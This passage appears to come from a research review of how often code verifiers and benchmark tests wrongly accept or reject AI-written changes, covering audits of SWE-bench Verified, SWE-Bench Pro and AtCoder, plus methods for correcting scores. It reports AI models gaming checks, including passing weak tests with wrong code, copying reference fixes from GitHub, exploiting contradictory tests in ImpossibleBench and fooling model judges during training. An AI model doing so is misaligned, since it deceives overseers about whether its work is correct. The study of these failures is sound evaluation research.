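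Later audits ran new tests. UTBoost (2025) used tests written by a language model and found 345 code changes that had wrongly passed, according to *RoboBugBench*. SWE-ABS (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and rejected about 20% of the previously accepted code changes from 30 leading entries. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that all 30 entries changed rank.

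Another audit, PatchDiff, found that 29.6% of accepted changes behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs. A difference is not necessarily an error, because an issue often leaves some behaviour unspecified. Manual review of differing changes confirmed only 28.6% as wrong, and most of the rest remained uncertain. If the reviewed changes were typical, about 8% of all accepted changes were definitely wrong, and many more were doubtful.

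Yao and colleagues tried to settle such doubts by starting from the task text. For each accepted attempt, a model lists what the task requires, looks for requirements the attempt may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and a second model judges that the task requires the tested behaviour. Across five recent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, 1,545 of 4,487 accepted attempts (34.4%) failed at least one such test. In one case, the official test checked that a compressed snapshot was smaller than another but never decompressed it. The accepted program made the snapshot smaller by cutting the end off valid compressed data, which made its format invalid.

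Of the attempts the benchmarks accepted, 34.4% were wrong. The benchmarks rejected another 4,375 attempts. If all of those were wrong, the official tests accepted 26% of all wrong attempts, which is their false-acceptance rate. If some were right, the rate was higher.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found a much lower share. Rajan examined 873 changes that had passed their tests and then served as training data for an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the issue, but a model that reviewed the differences judged only 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks that Yao and colleagues audited, model reviewers judged 12 of 1,344 accepted changes (0.9%) to be wrong.

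These audits probably disagree partly because they differed in how thoroughly they searched and what they counted. Yao and colleagues count an attempt as wrong if it misses even one requirement, however many the task has. Both audits also used a model to determine what a task requires, so both shares are uncertain.

Rajan also measured the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong change when a model searches for one. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, this was 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, the figure Gupta and Joshi cite. In the November revision, it was 22.4% of 49 tasks, and 57.8% when a stronger model searched. On three further tasks, the supposedly wrong changes that passed were actually the reference fix.

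"Wrong" again means only that the change behaves differently from the reference fix. For 8.2% of the tasks, or 21.8% with the stronger model, the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the issue. These figures count a task if the model finds even one wrong change that passes its tests, even when the tests reject 99% of wrong changes, so they are not false-acceptance rates. They matter most for training, where a model makes many attempts and earns a reward for any that pass.

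Some false acceptances come from the test environment rather than from gaps in the tests. The original SWE-Bench Pro grader ran the tests in the same environment the agent had just worked in, so alterations outside the submitted code could affect the verdict. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) copies each change into a fresh environment before testing it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an early repair experiment, where the PHP interpreter being repaired was also used to help judge its own tests.

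### Contest programs that passed the official tests

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) audited the official tests of AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site. Experts write such tests to judge many people's programs, so the tests might have fewer gaps than ones written for a single fix. The audit used 20,375 C++ programs that people had submitted to 106 problems and that AtCoder had accepted.

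Five coding agents wrote new tests. They saw each problem's statement and one correct solution, but neither the official tests nor the programs under audit. Tests from one agent, Codex, exposed 589 of the accepted programs (2.9%) as wrong, and the five agents' tests together exposed 906 (4.4%). More of the accepted programs may be wrong, because the new tests can miss faults too.

Xie and colleagues took several precautions against flagging correct programs as wrong. They took the expected output for each test from eight accepted solutions, then checked it against a sample of 80. This check cleared 125 of the 729 programs that Codex's tests had flagged, 123 of them on one problem where the eight solutions had given the wrong expected output. Another 15 programs differed from the expected output only by acceptable rounding.

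A separate program checked whether each test input obeyed the rules of the problem. Across the five agents, 1,094 accepted programs failed only on inputs that broke the rules. Without this check, the audit would have reported more than twice as many wrong programs.

The official tests still caught more of the programs that AtCoder had rejected than any one agent's tests did. They caught 93.6% in a rerun, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests and about 83% for random inputs. The official figure is below 100% mainly because the comparison leaves out programs that failed only by running too slowly. The researchers sampled accepted and rejected programs separately, so their counts don't directly give the site's false-acceptance rate.

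### Changes that maintainers would not merge

A change can resolve an issue and still be unfit for the project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, to judge changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed the work of five models on 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change.

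After adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. To measure this inconsistency, METR included 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those they reviewed. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

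The maintainers rejected some of the passing changes because they failed to resolve the issue or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests seldom cover. The rejections therefore do not show that half of the passing changes were wrong. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

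In an earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The two studies are hard to compare because the human changes averaged more than 500 lines in the earlier study and about 17 in the later one.

### Tests that demand what the task never said

A hidden test gives the verifier new evidence, but it can contain a requirement that the producer could not have known. *Relic* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating AI agents, proposes that a benchmark may hide test cases but not task requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, a hidden test can use any valid JSON file, however unusual, but it should not require the program to read YAML, a format the task never mentioned.

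Tests taken from a developer's fix often break this rule. OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and serious faults were found in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one issue is a request to add type hints to a tool's diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers added in their fix but the issue doesn't mention. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check anything.

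In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour missing from the task description. One reference fix resolved three issues with a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. OpenAI calls tests that require specific code details "narrow" and tests that check undescribed behaviour "wide", and both kinds are too strict.

Agents sometimes get a name or signature wrong even when the benchmark states it. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark that states the names and signatures a program needs. Agents failed its hidden tests at 1,304 stages. In 228 of these cases, the agent's code kept the tests from compiling, and mismatched interfaces caused 61% of those compilation failures.

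When a hidden test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, a model can still pass by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The fix was public, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

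A model with internet access can also look up the fix. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

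Most of the faults could cause false rejections. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. The remaining faulty tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark, had tests that were too strict or instructions that omitted or misdescribed what the tests required. The two reviews found similar numbers of tasks in which correct work could be rejected, and differed mainly in how many had weak tests.

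A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best score OpenAI reports on the 731 tasks is 80.3%, more than a model could reach if it failed every task that could reject correct work. Models must have passed some of these tasks by remembering the fix, following the project's conventions or getting lucky.

Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and removed 89. Their team included 23 engineers who spent 404 hours on the review. The table counts each of the 480 repaired or removed tasks once, under its main fault.

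| Main fault | Usual effect | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or software environment | Rejects correct changes | 247 |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | Rejects correct changes | 141 |
| Too few tests, or tests of incidental details | Accepts incomplete changes | 34 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | Makes the task too easy | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Rejects correct changes | 15 |
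| Other | Varies | 21 |

The 480 repaired tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, about twice the share that OpenAI found to be broken. The share is higher because many of the repairs were minor. For 223 tasks, the team changed only grading files, for example to stop the grader from running every test in a project, which could exhaust the machine's memory.

The missing requirements could be equally small. In one task, agents had to use the name of an application's folder when no other name was available. Two agents did this and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", because the reference fix removes the ".app" ending, which the instructions had not mentioned. The repair added this requirement to the instructions.

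### How the choice of tasks affects the count

OpenAI's 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 it audited in SWE-bench Verified, all of which a model had kept failing. Tests that reject correct changes can cause such failures, so faulty tasks are probably more common in this group than in the full benchmark. The faulty tasks the audit found make up 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because the other 362 were not examined. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, which is below that minimum.

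Aggarwal and Hu examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models each task's description and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task's tests as too strict when both models predicted some would fail. Among tasks that earlier reviews or agents' results had already classified, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro, but they had no known sound tasks from SWE-Bench Pro to check the second figure against.

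They flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the 30 leading entries had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had solved. An audit of only the unsolved tasks would therefore suggest that nearly every test in the benchmark was too strict.

An audit's starting point also affects which kind of error it can find. OpenAI's February audit began with tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to miss weak tests, which make tasks easier to pass. Yao and colleagues began with accepted attempts, so they could find false acceptances but not correct attempts that the tests had rejected. Such audits can prove that a particular test is faulty, often with an example anyone can rerun, but they can't give a general error rate. Wu and colleagues compared 33 studies and benchmarks on whether code fixes are correct, and declined to pool the reported rates because the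 rates came from different groups of changes and different checking methods.

METR found few false rejections. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue (3.7%). With so few issues, the true share could be as high as about 18%. The maintainers rejected a third of the human changes that the projects had merged, so they may have rejected other valid changes too.

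### Repairing tests in both directions

To check whether the flagged tests were too strict, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen them. They then regraded 2,186 changes from the 30 leading entries. These changes had failed the tests for their issue but had not broken anything else, and 61% of them passed the looser tests.

Some of these changes may still be wrong, because loosening a test can remove a useful check along with the unfair one. In one task, a date-entry form crashes when someone submits a very large year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't specified in the issue, so it rejects a reasonable fix that returns the submitted values. A repaired test that checked only for crashes would accept that fix, but it would also accept a form that silently replaced the date with today's, because it would no longer check what the form returned.

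Aggarwal and Hu measured this effect by forcing the model to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 changes that had failed on these tasks, 29% passed the loosened tests. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 passes. The researchers read some of the changes for those five tasks. On four of the tasks, the changes they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

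The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests were too strict, but it doesn't show how many of the newly accepted changes were correct. Counting all of them as correct would raise the leading entries' scores by up to 12 percentage points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

They kept a loosened test only if the old code still failed it, the reference fix passed it, and other changes that had passed the original test still passed it. A test that is too loose can meet all three conditions. For example, one repaired test requires a file path for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, but accepts any absolute path that contains "pylint". It would accept /tmp/pylint, which the issue doesn't support.

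Adding stricter tests carries the opposite risk, that they will reject correct changes. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block wrong changes, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the reference fix. Running each new test on the reference fix catches this mistake, but it can't catch tests that demand an incidental detail of the reference fix, because the reference fix passes them. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests generated with the help of a reference version raised false alarms, partly because they demanded such details.

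A repair therefore needs examples of correct changes written in different ways, which the new test should accept, and of wrong changes, which it should reject. Running the new test on these examples is safer than asking a model whether the repair works. In Rajan's experiment, a model judge classified seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was.

Dan and colleagues avoided loosening tests. When a task's instructions omitted a requirement, they added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed. They removed most tasks with faulty tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so few of them can still have tests that reject every correct solution.

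These checks mainly guard against false rejection. To guard against false acceptance, the team confirmed that every task fails when no change is submitted, but this is weak evidence that the tests reject changes that are nearly right. When Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, a model found wrong changes that passed the tests for 23 of them.

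## How verifier error is estimated and what biases the estimate

To measure a verifier's errors, researchers need to know which outputs are correct. They determine this in six main ways, each with its own bias.

| Source of ground truth | What can go wrong | Effect on the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger test suite | It misses some faults and rejects some correct programs | Missed faults hide false acceptances, and unfair tests add spurious ones |
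| A reference program | It shares the output's mistake, or differs from it harmlessly | A shared mistake hides false acceptances, and a harmless difference adds spurious ones |
| Expert adjudication | Experts overlook errors, disagree, or follow a verdict they have seen | The verifier looks too accurate if the experts saw its verdicts |
| Planted faults | Real faults are of other kinds, or harder to spot | The rate holds only for the planted mix |
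| Matched correct and faulty items | A "correct" item contains an accidental fault | False rejection looks too high |
| Tasks with no legitimate solution | The outputs differ from ordinary mistakes | Every pass is a false acceptance, but the rate may not apply to other tasks |

Small flaws in the ground truth distort the measured false-acceptance rate most when few outputs are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are wrong and a verifier accepts 10 of them, a false-acceptance rate of 10%. If the stronger test suite used as ground truth also fails 30 of the 900 correct programs, and the verifier accepted all 30, the measured rate will be 40 out of 130, or 31%. Something similar happened with MBPP, where Zhang could confirm an error in only about half of the apparent false acceptances.

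When an objection to a program names a valid input, running a reference program on that input can settle the dispute. Dong compared 20 programs that a model auditor had rejected, even though they had passed their hidden tests, with a reference on the inputs named in the auditor's objections. Two programs gave different outputs from the reference, and nine agreed with it on every input. The objections to the other nine contained no valid input, so the comparison could neither confirm nor refute them.

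Expert labels are less independent if the experts know the verifier's decision. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), people checked a model judge's decisions about whether recommended items were in a catalogue. The labelling form showed them the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges would bias their labels towards agreeing with the judge.

When researchers estimate verifier error by planting faults, the estimate depends on the kind of fault they plant. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) put errors into answer keys that listed several acceptable answers, then asked models to review the keys. The models objected to keys with an added wrong answer about 30 percentage points more often than to clean keys. For keys with a missing answer, the difference was only 9 points and could have been due to chance. A study that only added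 wrong answers would therefore make these models look much more reliable than one that only removed acceptable answers.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the unit tests of programming tasks so that they contradict the task text, which removes the need to judge each program separately. A program that follows the text must fail, so any program that passes has violated it. The pass rate measures how often models exploit a bad test, but not how often a sound test suite misses an honest mistake. Nor does it measure ordinary false rejections, because the altered tests reject every correct program by design.

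### Faults in the "correct" items

Matched items, such as the correct answers that served as controls in the amendment-record study, let researchers measure false-acceptance and false-rejection rates on similar material. But if an item labeled correct has a defect, a verifier that rightly rejects it is counted as wrong. Eight of the 12 supposedly clean reports that Dong's model auditor rejected had defects, such as a wrong account of where an input came from or a unit that the program's documentation contradicted. Excluding those eight lowers the auditor's false-rejection rate from 16% to 6%.

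Automatic checks on an experiment can miss such mistakes. In another of Dong's experiments, the auditor read the wrong program 384 times. The automatic checks passed because they tested only whether every condition used the same program. The AI agent running the study found the mistake when it noticed that a displayed program returned exactly the value that the hidden tests were supposed to reject.

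The official verifiers that supply the ground truth need checking too. *VerifierBench* began with 267 tasks and removed 45 because their official verifiers had defects. For 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In one check, the researchers altered a single condition in the official verifier and required the verdict on at least one test case to change. If no verdict changed, the test cases couldn't show whether a verifier applied that condition correctly.

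*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks before using official verdicts as ground truth, and also drops any wrong output that the official verifier accepts. This makes the labels more reliable, but it may remove the hardest cases and make the verifiers under study look better than they are.

Labels can also be accurate but record something different from what the verifier judges. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in the source passages for each of 300 questions. For example, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. Three models answered from the altered passages, then the same three judged all the answers against the original passages. An automatic label recorded whether each answer had repeated the planted claim.

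On the 275 questions that passed every validity check, the judges gave 1,087 verdicts on answers labelled as avoiding the planted claim. They reported an error in 209 of these, an apparent false-rejection rate of 19%. A human reviewer examined 25 of these rejections and confirmed none of them as a false alarm. Twenty-two of the answers contained a different error, two had the wrong label, and one case was unclear. The different errors led to rejections because the judges were looking for any error, while the label covered only the planted claim. For example, one answer avoided the planted claim about the US securities regulator but linked the regulator to an accounting rule that the source attributed to another body.

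The count of apparent false acceptances was also too high, since only six of the nine that the reviewer examined were real misses. These counts can't be turned into corrected rates, because a single reviewer examined cases chosen to cover different kinds of answer. Of the 209 rejections, 176 were of responses that declined to answer or reported conflicting evidence, and whether such a response is wrong depends partly on how strictly one reads the sources.

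### Scoring a catch by its reason

A verifier can also reject a wrong output for a bad reason. If researchers count every rejection of a wrong output as a detected fault, a verifier that rejects 16% of outputs at random will appear to detect 16% of the faults.

In Dong's study of data tables, the auditor rejected 65 faulty tables but identified the planted fault in only 61. For the other four, it asked for fuller descriptions of the columns. It also rejected four clean tables, each with the same request. Counting rejections alone would treat that request as a success on the four faulty tables and a mistake on the four clean ones, although the auditor had noticed no difference between them.

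The verifier's reason for rejecting an output also matters, because a producer given the wrong reason may change something that was right and leave the fault in place.

Programs can do part of this scoring. When Selvam and Ghosh's judges reported an error, they cited an altered passage 94.0% to 98.5% of the time. Their wording of the wrong claim contained the planted value only 71.0% to 83.6% of the time, mainly because they often paraphrased, so exact text matching would have missed many sound objections. Judging a reason by its meaning requires another verifier, which can also make errors. In Dong's studies, models rated the reasons, and some of those ratings were made after the results were known.

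### What a small sample can rule out

If a verifier accepts none of 25 wrong outputs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-acceptance rate is about 11.3%. A verifier with that rate would reject all 25 wrong outputs about 5% of the time if the trials were independent, since 0.887^25 is about 0.05. Lowering the bound below 1% takes 299 trials without a false acceptance. When there are no false acceptances, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of the bound, which for 25 trials is 12%.

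Selvam and Ghosh report the same 12% bound for genuine false alarms among the rejections they reviewed. The bound rises to 18% if the unclear case was a false alarm. Both bounds are valid only for a random sample, and theirs was not random.

The bound also requires independent trials, and outputs for the same problem are rarely independent. Suppose the 25 outputs are five attempts at each of five problems, and the verifier always treats attempts at the same problem alike. Then there are only five independent trials, and the bound is 45%.

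Real correlations are weaker than this but still large. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts at the same problem. Eight such attempts count as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones, by the same formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two votes. A sample of 800 outputs, eight from each of 100 problems, therefore counts as about 170 independent outputs. The margin of error on a 10% rate is then about 4.5 percentage points, instead of the 2 it would be if all 800 were independent.

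Researchers therefore calculate intervals by problem. A common method, the cluster bootstrap, draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all the outputs for each, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Chen and colleagues used this method for an experiment in which each problem had one test suite that checked every program written for it. They had 2,464 programs but only 164 problems, so treating the programs as independent would have made their results look far too precise.

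The bootstrap is unreliable for rare errors. In Dong's simulations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time when that rate was 3%. If the sample contains no errors, every redraw also contains none, so the bootstrap gives an interval of zero to zero. The exact bound, with each problem counted as one trial, is safer there.

### Correcting an imperfect verifier's score

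Once researchers know a verifier's error rates, they can correct the share of outputs it accepts. Let c be the true share of correct outputs, a the false-acceptance rate and t the true-acceptance rate, which is 1 minus the false-rejection rate. The verifier accepts a share t of the correct outputs and a share a of the wrong ones, so

observed acceptance = t·c + a·(1 − c).

Solving for c gives

c = (observed acceptance − a) ÷ (t − a).

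If a verifier accepts 20% of incorrect outputs (a), 95% of correct outputs (t) and 62% of all outputs, the true share of correct outputs is (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 56%. With these rates, the verifier's overall acceptance rate overstates the share of correct outputs when that share is below 80% and understates it above that.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

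If the 62% comes from 1,000 outputs, and people have labelled 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones to estimate a and t, the basic version of their formula gives the corrected 56% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The raw score has a margin of only 3 points, so its interval, 59% to 65%, excludes the corrected estimate. Having the judge examine more outputs can't reduce the corrected estimate's margin below about 5.6 points, because the estimates of a and t would still rest on only 200 human labels.

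People could instead label 200 random outputs without using the judge, which in this example also gives a margin of 7 points. The formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs must be more than about 85% accurate before correcting its scores can beat direct labelling, even with unlimited verdicts. They tested seven judges on user votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

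The correction needs particular care when the thing being measured is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar pairs of points made by different reviewers of scientific papers. On labelled pairs, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it marked 5% of new pairs as similar, the corrected share would be about 2%. But with three errors in 94, its true error rate on dissimilar pairs could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%, so the true share of similar pairs could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty. They also account for the relatedness of pairs from the same paper, by resampling whole papers.

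The correction becomes unstable when a verifier accepts correct and wrong outputs at similar rates. Suppose it accepts 60% of correct outputs, 50% of wrong ones, and 55% overall. The corrected share of correct outputs is 50%, but it falls to 38% if the false-acceptance rate is really 52%, and rises to 58% if that rate is really 48%. If the verifier accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, the formula's denominator is zero and the overall acceptance rate contains no information about the true share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case from its analysis of the formula.

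Too few labels can produce impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected shares for that catalogue fell below zero.

The formula cannot correct for missed defects when the judge flags none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customer transactions and flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected number of defects was zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates. Where the judge did flag defects, the paper treats the corrected number as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Nobody had measured how often the judge flagged sound work, and its detection rate of about 20% was measured over kinds of defect, while the flags were counted by conversation turn.

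Even a successful adjustment corrects only the estimate of the overall share, not the individual verdicts. The catalogue judge made 24 errors, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other. These largely cancelled in the estimated share, which shifted by 4 percentage points, but all 24 affect anyone who relies on the individual verdicts.

### Error rates that change with the producer

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct outputs changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. But those rates can depend on which model produced the outputs. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the judge accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's.

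Suppose researchers measure the 32% on the weak model and then use it to correct the strong model's score. If the strong model is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers, it accepts about 93% of all the model's answers. The correction raises this score to 96%, further from the true 80%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. By the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. After correction with the same error rates for both models, it was 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from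 wrong ones for Gemma, with a t − a of 0.09, than for Qwen, with 0.38.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample of the model's outputs. It adjusts this share by the difference between the judge's scores on the sample and on the full set, giving the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each model, the difference in t − a between models, and an interval for each, and weakening the conclusion when these look bad.

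A change in problem difficulty can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi note that in Zhou and colleagues' study, 49.0% of correct answers were wrongly rejected on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. An error rate measured on easy problems would be useless for correcting scores on hard ones.

A low error rate on known exploits is only limited evidence that a verifier will stay reliable when a model trains against it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained a judge on phrases that had fooled it. The average number of false acceptances during later training runs fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found phrases that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on a fixed set of outputs understate how often training leads to exploitable errors, but they found no study that measured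 this directly.

They therefore propose that studies of training with automatic verifiers report the following.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its identity, version and answer-extraction settings, what it covers, what unit it judges, its output limit, and separately the grader used for the final evaluation |
| Verifier error | Both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training (or t − a with an interval); whether errors are random or follow a pattern; results of attacks on model judges; how often the verifier gives no valid verdict |
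| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward, the final and best versions of the model, success in one try and in several, and variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, comparisons with random rewards and rewards for format alone, benchmarks newer than the model, a check for leaked test data, and results by problem and category |
| Rewards without answer keys | How often the rewards themselves are right, as well as how often the model's guessed answers are |
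| Data and release | An audit of the reference answers, the filtering of any training data taken from another model, and the published verdicts and code |

Measuring error at the start and end of training would show whether the model had learned to exploit the verifier. The protocol also includes separate measurements of false acceptances and false rejections, which is especially important when a model has written the verifier.

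### Verifiers that models write

In *VerifierBench*, 19 models wrote checking programs for 222 agent tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. On tasks that change the state of a simulated environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the solutions designed to fool them and only 23% of the correct ones. An estimate based only on how often they accepted solutions designed to fool them would therefore put their error rate at zero.

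For a task that involved handling a customer's request about a credit card, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. As a result, the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. The model's tests did not reveal the mistake because its sample solution omitted the same query, and the model never checked that any complete correct solution passed.

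*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents check what a requirement says or merely copy the code they have seen. Each of its 291 tasks gives the agent one written requirement and a working implementation, and the agent writes tests for the requirement. The researchers then ran these tests on the original implementation, one that violates the requirement, and at least one that differs only in ways the requirement allows.

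| Agent | Accepted the violation | Rejected a correct implementation | Made neither mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.2% of tasks | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 34.7% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.3% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 25.8% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had clearly the lowest false acceptance rate, but GLM-5.3 wrote fully accurate tests slightly more often. The true false rejection rates are probably higher than measured, because the researchers tried only a few of the correct implementations that each requirement allows.

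On 100 of the tasks, the researchers repeated the experiment but showed the agents the faulty implementation. In both versions, they told the agents to follow the written requirement, not the code, but the share of tasks with fully accurate tests still fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. The agents' tests rejected the original, correct implementation on between 12% and 41% of tasks, up from between 0% and 15% in the first version.

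Chen and colleagues found even more false rejections when older, smaller models wrote tests from a task description alone. Test suites that four Qwen2.5 models wrote for HumanEval problems rejected at least 94% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. In a separate audit of 164 suites by one of these models, 70% ran properly but failed the benchmark's own solution, usually because the model got an expected output wrong. The models wrote each suite in one attempt, without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning narrowed the gap between how well a Claude Opus model judged programs and how well it wrote tests, but it did not narrow the gap for GPT-5.1.

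Chen and colleagues removed most of the false rejections by discarding every test suite that rejected a known correct program. Among the remaining suites, false rejection of other correct programs fell to 5% or less, but only 20% to 39% of the Qwen suites passed the filter. For one model, replacing the wrong expected outputs with those of the known correct program raised the usable share of suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs.

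The filter requires a correct program, which in practice may be what the user is trying to obtain. The low false-rejection rate also depended on which models wrote the programs used to measure it. In the main test, Qwen models wrote both the programs and the suites. When Chen and colleagues used correct programs from other models, the filtered suites' false-rejection rate rose from 1.0% to 6.4%.
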